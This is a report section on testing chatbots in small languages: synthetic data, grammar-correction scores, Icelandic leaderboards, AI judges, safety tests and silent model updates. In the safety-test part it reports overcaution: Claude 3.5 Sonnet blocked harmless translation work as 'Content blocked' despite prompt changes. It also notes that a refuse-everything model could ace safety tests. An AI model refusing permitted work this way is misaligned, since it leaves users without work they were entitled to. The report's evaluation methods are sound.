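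Some projects deliberately generate text with models. In *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) tried this for Hausa, which has about 80 million speakers, and Fongbe, a language of Benin with about two million. They sent GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash 150 prompts for each language, asking for text such as folktales, recipes, dialogues and definitions. They counted a reply as usable if it had at least 20 tokens and a language identifier recognised it as the right language.

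| Model | Usable Hausa words per request | Usable Fongbe words per request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 154.6 | 57.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0 | 1.4 |

The language identifier recognised all of GPT-4o Mini's Hausa replies as Hausa but only 53 per cent of its Fongbe replies as Fongbe, partly because the model mixed in French or English. Strict prompts raised the Fongbe share to 88 per cent. One prompt forbade French and told the model to describe a concept in other Fongbe words if it did not know the right word. Gemini reached 100 per cent with such prompts, but its replies averaged only 17 words and most were too short to count. Letters, news items, recipes and dialogues yielded the most Hausa text.

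None of this shows that the text was correct. Adjovi and colleagues used only automatic measures. Fongbe marks tone with accents, so that *kó* means "harvest" and *kò* means "build", and a reply with the wrong marks could still count as usable. They advise projects to filter the output, label it as synthetic and have native speakers validate it before production use. They obtained about 32,000 usable words from GPT-4o Mini for under ten cents, so checking would account for nearly all the cost. At 1,000 words an hour, two reviewers who each read the 8,574 Fongbe words alone would need about 17 hours between them.

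A speaker also has to edit generated text before it can be used to correct the model that wrote it. Unedited text could start the same loop as the Wikipedia editions that non-speakers filled with machine translation.

Automatic transcripts of real speech are less risky, because the speaker chose the words. In *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua* (2026), Huaman, Gamarra Lafuente and colleagues added 30 hours of automatic transcripts to 36 hours that people had checked. Their best speech recogniser's word error rate fell from 13.6 to 3.2 per cent on spontaneous speech. It fell only from 35 to 27 per cent on recordings from radio and social media, so the project still needed more varied material.

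A few contributors may deliberately submit wrong forms. Projects can limit the damage by assigning reviewers at random, mixing in sentences with known answers, and restricting how much a newcomer can add before someone checks their work. If the project records who submitted what, it can also remove everything from one account. These measures also help with careless volunteers, who are probably more common.

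### Pay and the burden on a few speakers

There is little good evidence on whether pay improves corrections. Huaman and colleagues offered vouchers and certificates in their campaign for Puno Quechua, which has about 465,000 speakers in Peru. Of the 396 people who registered, 151 (38 per cent) contributed and 31 completed the campaign. At Awal, 23 per cent contributed, but the vouchers may not explain the difference. Huaman and colleagues had no group without vouchers, and their contributors spoke into a phone, which is easier than writing Tamazight as Awal's contributors did.

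Most of the checking falls on people who can read and write the language. Volunteers had validated 88 per cent of the Puno Quechua recordings of prepared sentences but less than 15 per cent of the spontaneous speech. According to *Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice* (2025), somebody has to transcribe each spontaneous answer before other speakers can check it. Huaman and colleagues attribute the low figure to how few people can write Quechua. Contributions can also be concentrated among a few people. For Pashto, Jahani and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.94, on a scale where 0 means everyone contributed equally and values near 1 mean a few people supplied almost everything.

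A project can protect its most fluent elders by sending them only the difficult cases. Suppose it has 5,000 corrections, two ordinary reviewers spend two minutes each on every one, and they disagree on 15 per cent. An elder then spends five minutes on each dispute:

ordinary review = 5,000 × 2 × 2 minutes ≈ 333 hours

disputed cases = 750 × 5 minutes ≈ 63 hours

An elder who reviewed everything at the same pace would need 417 hours. At the $25 to $50 an hour that outside organisations have paid Lakota elders, the review would cost about $10,000 to $20,000. Paying by the hour is better than paying by the sentence, which rewards rushing.

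Websites reach few elders. Speakers aged sixty or over supplied less than 0.1 per cent of the Pashto clips. Öktem and Boudichat noticed that elderly women living abroad mixed fewer foreign words into their Tamazight than younger people did, but Awal's translation tool requires typing. A younger speaker could instead visit an elder, read two versions of a sentence aloud and write down which the elder prefers and why. Working through the 63 hours of disputed cases at two hours a week would take about seven months.

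## Testing whether the model improved

Suppose speakers have sent 200 checked corrections to OpenAI, and a new version of ChatGPT comes out. Since the speakers cannot look inside it, they can test it by giving it the same prompts they gave the old version and comparing the answers. They need to plan the comparison carefully, because even an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

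### Building a test from reported errors

The community's error reports are the obvious source of test items because they already contain the prompts and the corrected answers. For example, a tester might ask the model for "I have red trousers" in South Sámi and count the Norwegian-style "I own red trousers" as a failure.

A test made only of reported errors will show an improvement even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose the model gets a certain plural wrong 40 per cent of the time. People report the plural when it is wrong, but the next answer still has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The community should therefore run every item several times on the old version of the model and use those results, rather than the original reports, as the baseline.

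The test should also include sentences that the model already gets right, since an update may cause it to get them wrong. It should include several sentences for each rule, with different words in each. A model that now writes "Mine are red trousers" but still writes "I own a blue boat" may have memorised one sentence without learning the construction.

Even a real improvement may have nothing to do with the community's corrections. Claude's Icelandic improved greatly without any known agreement with Iceland. To test whether its corrections helped, a community could group its reported errors by rule, toss a coin for each rule, and at first send the company only the groups that came up heads. If accuracy rises by 30 points on the rules it sent and 10 on the others, the corrections probably helped. If both rise by 20, the model probably just got better at the language overall. The community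 can send the remaining errors after the test.

Speakers should score the answers without knowing which version of the model produced them. Otherwise, people who have spent months on corrections may rate the new version too highly.

### The North Sámi experiment

One of the few published tests of a chatbot's grammar in a Sámi language compared ChatGPT with GramDivvun, a grammar checker that applies rules written by linguists. Pirinen and Wiechetek (2025), in *Exploring Limitations and Risks of LLM-Based Grammatical Error Correction for Indigenous Languages*, gave both systems 101 North Sámi sentences, some without errors and the rest with one or more. They asked ChatGPT, in one line of English, to correct the grammar.

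The researchers measured precision and recall:

precision = correct changes ÷ all changes the system made

recall = errors corrected properly ÷ all errors in the text

A change counted only if the system found the exact error and supplied the right form. F0.5 combines the two measures and gives more weight to precision, because a learner may trust a false correction:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

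| Measure | ChatGPT | GramDivvun |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its changes that were correct (precision) | 17% | 58% |
| Share of the errors it corrected (recall) | 13% | 60% |
| Combined score (F0.5) | 0.16 | 0.58 |

About five in six of ChatGPT's changes were wrong, and it left seven in eight errors uncorrected. Many people write *dáinnalágiin*, "in this way", as one word, although the standard requires two. GramDivvun split it correctly, while ChatGPT replaced it with *dáidnalaččat*, which isn't a word. In another sentence, ChatGPT changed "manuscripts" to "children". GramDivvun made mistakes too, such as changing the name Hijiri to Hiiri.

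Pirinen and Wiechetek belong to the group that develops GramDivvun, and the sentences came from an existing collection of errors, which may have favoured their system. The paper lists only 27 errors of the four targeted types, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps of more than 40 points.

The scores are also old. The researchers presented them in early March 2025 without naming the version of ChatGPT or the date of the test, and they noted that the system had changed drastically before the paper was printed. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on a newer model, and current models probably do much better. Anyone with the sentences and a fluent speaker to mark the answers could easily repeat it. Sámi AI Lab is developing a broader test of language and cultural knowledge, and has worked with a research group in Tartu to bring Northern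 Sámi into a 2026 machine translation competition.

### What a small test can prove

A score on 100 items is less precise than it looks. If a model gets 80 right, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 8 points either way:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.078

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many test items. A community can learn more from a small test by comparing the old and new versions of the model item by item, since only the items on which one version does better help show whether the update improved the model.

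Suppose an update fixes seven of the 100 items and breaks two. Accuracy rises by 5 points. If the update made no real difference, each of the nine changed items would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like nine tosses of a coin. The chance of seven or more improvements would be:

(36 + 9 + 1) ÷ 2⁹ = 46 ÷ 512 ≈ 0.09

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get seven, eight and nine improvements. Including equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles the probability to 0.18. A model that was no better would produce a split this uneven almost one time in five, which is too often to claim that the model improved.

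At the same rates, a test of 200 items would show 14 fixed and four broken, with a probability of about 0.03. Six fixed and none broken would also give about 0.03, even on 100 items. A result of 0.18 doesn't prove that the update failed, because the test may have been too small to detect a modest gain.

Repeated runs help to distinguish the effect of an update from ordinary variation in the model's answers. A community could run each item five times on both versions and count it as fixed only if the old version failed at least four times and the new one succeeded at least four times. Five runs of 100 items provide weaker evidence than 500 different items would, because the same 100 sentences may happen to suit one version.

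### The Icelandic leaderboard and translated tests

Iceland has tested models in public for longer than most small language communities. Miðeind's leaderboard covered 59 models by October 2025. Besides the four tests of gap-filling, error-spotting, inflection and Icelandic knowledge, it has 900 reading questions and a set of American school science questions. The overall score is the average of all six. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 82.6, but it scored about 94 in both reading and science and 52.7 in Icelandic culture and history. The individual scores are therefore much more useful than the average for judging a particular correction.

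The science questions were machine-translated into Icelandic, which can spoil a test. Ingimundarson and colleagues found a question about how Louis Pasteur's work on milk benefits people that called him "Louis Guðmundsson". The translation had apparently replaced foreign surnames with Icelandic ones. In another version of the same test, used by the European leaderboard EuroEval, one question consisted of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. The researchers also sampled 250 items from a translated version of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and found none that were valid. Miðeind leaves that test out.

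Tests that people supposedly translated can have similar faults. According to its creators, only human experts translated the reading test, but one answer that lists place names translates "Turkey" as *kalkúnn*, the bird, instead of *Tyrkland*, the country.

Sentences written in the language are safer, but someone still has to check them. EuroEval takes sentences from Icelandic sources, many of them parliamentary speeches, and creates errors by deleting a word or swapping two adjacent words. In at least one case, the shortened sentence is still correct Icelandic, so a model that accepts it is marked wrong. *An Icelandic Linguistic Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) uses items that native speakers built by hand, which avoids this problem but limits how many they can produce.

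Ingimundarson and colleagues did not measure how much the flaws change the rankings. A strong model can often infer what a badly translated question means, so a test with such questions may still separate strong models from weak ones, but it is a poor guide to whether a model writes natural Icelandic.

A test's format also affects the score. In *Icelandic Math Eval*, a test built from mathematics competitions, scores differed by 6.7 points between two ways of testing, which suggests that multiple-choice questions overstate what models can do. *Do Large Language Models Grasp the Grammar?* (2026) found only a weak correlation between translation and grammar scores in Luxembourgish, so a good translation score can't replace a grammar test. Someone checking a corrected verb ending should therefore have the model write the verb, rather than rely on multiple-choice questions or translation scores.

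### Keeping test items out of training

If a community publishes its test, a crawler may copy the questions and answers into the next model's training data. The model can then score well by recalling the answers, even if its grammar is no better. A developer that trains on most of the web will collect such tests even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

A community could publish 100 test items to show developers what it wants and keep another 100 private, with the same mix of rules and difficulty. If the public score rises by 20 points and the private score by 3, the model was probably trained on the public items. The private items can also leak, because each test sends its prompts to the company. The community should use an account whose terms exclude training on its prompts, and it should never rate the answers or include the correct ones in a prompt. It can also replace some of the private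 items each year with new ones based on recently reported errors.

Keeping the test sentences private makes it harder for outsiders to check the test. A university in another country could hold a copy and confirm the score without publishing the sentences.

### Teachers as testers

A list of errors may not show whether a chatbot is useful in a classroom. In *A protocol for evaluating AI chatbots’ capabilities for low-resource language teachers*, Swinehart, Nguyen and Yeh (2025) tried a simpler method with 46 instructors of 26 languages. The instructors gave Microsoft Copilot a series of language-teaching prompts, then rated its answers on a four-point scale for the quality of the language, whether they completed the task and how useful they were for the instructor's own teaching. The instructors could also comment in their own words.

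The instructors rated Copilot's performance higher in languages with more data, but those teaching low-resource and extremely low-resource languages still generally found its output potentially useful. An experienced teacher can turn a text with three wrong endings into a good exercise, but a learner working alone might memorise the errors. A community should therefore report usefulness and correctness separately.

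The trial averaged fewer than two instructors per language, too few to rank the languages reliably. The protocol is better suited to a community where the same ten teachers rate the old and new versions of a model on identical prompts. Their comments may also identify phrasing that sounds translated, which is easy to miss in a test of single words.

### When an AI judge is good enough

Scoring takes up most of the speakers' time. Another model may be able to do it, depending on what the scoring requires. In *WikiQA-IS*, Arnardóttir, Einarsson and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark answers about Icelandic culture and found strong agreement with human markers. On Miðeind's leaderboard, GPT-4o compares each answer with a correct one and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points. This requires enough Icelandic to tell whether two answers mean the same thing, but not the ability to recognise a well-written Icelandic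 sentence.

AI judges are much less reliable when they have to assess the language itself, as they did with Kannada and Bashkir. A judge with the same gaps as the model under test will accept the same wrong word endings. So it is reasonable to use an AI judge for factual questions that have reference answers, and speakers for naturalness and grammar.

A program can grade many grammar items without a judge. If the test asks for the plural of a noun, the program can compare the answer with a list of accepted forms. GramDivvun could also screen longer North Sámi answers, but two in five of its changes were wrong in the 2025 test, so a speaker would have to check the sentences it flagged.

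Before relying on an AI judge, a community should have speakers score about 100 answers and compare their scores with the judge's. It should repeat this check whenever the company updates the judge, because a stricter judge can make an unchanged model look worse.

### Safety tests in the language

A model can improve its grammar and still give dangerous answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes how the model responded to harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. It responded safely to 94.67 per cent of them without a system prompt, and to 99.53 per cent with the one Anthropic uses on its website. These figures combine the results for seven widely spoken languages, so a speaker of Greenlandic can learn little from them about how safely the model responds in Greenlandic.

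The difference between the two figures also shows why a community should test the product its members use. Another company's app may run the same model with different instructions and fewer protections.

A useful local test would include dangerous requests, messages from people in crisis and ordinary medical questions, all written by speakers of the language rather than translated word for word. It also needs harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get full marks. When Miðeind used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate harmless text into Chinese, the model kept returning a "Content blocked" message. *Miðeind at WMT25 General Machine Translation Task and Terminology Translation Task* (Ingólfsdóttir, Jónsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that no change to the prompt reliably prevented this, and that the team had to switch to another company's model.

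Markers should record whether the model understood the request. A model that answers a question about poisons with a soup recipe has misunderstood the question, not refused it, and the next version may understand the question and answer it.

A perfect score on a small safety test is weak reassurance. If the model gives an unsafe answer to 6 per cent of such requests, it still has about a one in 20 chance of passing 50 in a row:

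0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

### Languages missing from system cards

Developers could spare communities some of this work by publishing results for each language, but an average is of little use to them. Anthropic's card gives Fable 5.1 an average score of 94.0 per cent across 42 languages on Global-MMLU, and 93.0 per cent on a test covering English and ten Indian languages. The card doesn't give separate scores for any of these languages, although Anthropic's web page on multilingual support does for some languages. The 42 languages include Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, each with millions of speakers, but not Icelandic, Māori, Greenlandic or any Sámi language.

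An average of this kind can hide a serious regression. If accuracy in one of the 42 languages fell by 20 points and the others stayed the same, the average would fall by less than half a point:

20 ÷ 42 ≈ 0.48

Fable 5.1 scored 0.4 points higher than its predecessor on this test, which Anthropic ran only once. Anthropic acknowledges in the card that the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

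The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a more targeted approach, in which OpenAI worked with outside researchers and language facilitators on tests in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. These are all large languages, but a developer could work the same way with a Māori or Sámi institution. A system card could also list the languages that a developer's products offer but nobody has tested.

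### Regressions and silent updates

A newer or larger model isn't always better in a small language. Ingólfsdóttir and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote better Icelandic than the newer Claude 4 models, and Miðeind's leaderboard showed the same result. They kept the older model in their translation service until Gemini 2.5 Pro proved better. On a public leaderboard for Irish, the smaller Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemini 3 Pro, according to Údarás na Gaeltachta's *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8* (2026).

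A model can fall in rank without getting worse. GPT-5 dropped from second to sixth on the Irish leaderboard in June 2026 because new models entered above it, but its Irish was presumably as good as before.

Miðeind could compare the Claude models because they had separate names and the older one was still available. On a chatbot's website, the company can change the system prompt or a safety filter, or replace the model, while keeping the same name on the screen, so users may not know that anything has changed. A different model may also answer some of the questions. For example, when Fable 5.1's safety filter blocks a request about biology, the older Opus 5 can answer instead, so a test that includes medical questions might measure both models.

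A short, frequent test can catch many silent changes. A community could choose 40 items that the model has always answered correctly and have a program run them every week. If an update breaks 5 per cent of such items, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

A single failure could still be due to chance, so the program should repeat the item several times before it alerts anyone. If the failure persists, speakers can run the full test.

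The community should save every answer with the date, the prompt, the product and any version name it can find. Speakers can then score old and new answers side by side even after the company has withdrawn the old model. Access to the old version still matters because speakers can't use saved answers to compare the versions on new questions.

A month of access to both the old and new versions would be enough for a community to test a change. Running 200 items three times on each version produces 1,200 answers. If two speakers each spend half a minute on every answer, scoring takes 20 hours, or two weeks for five volunteers who each give two hours a week. The company would also need to announce each change in advance, including changes to the system prompt, and show a version number beside every answer. If the new version scored worse, the community could then tell the company which change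 had caused the regression while the company could still restore the old version.
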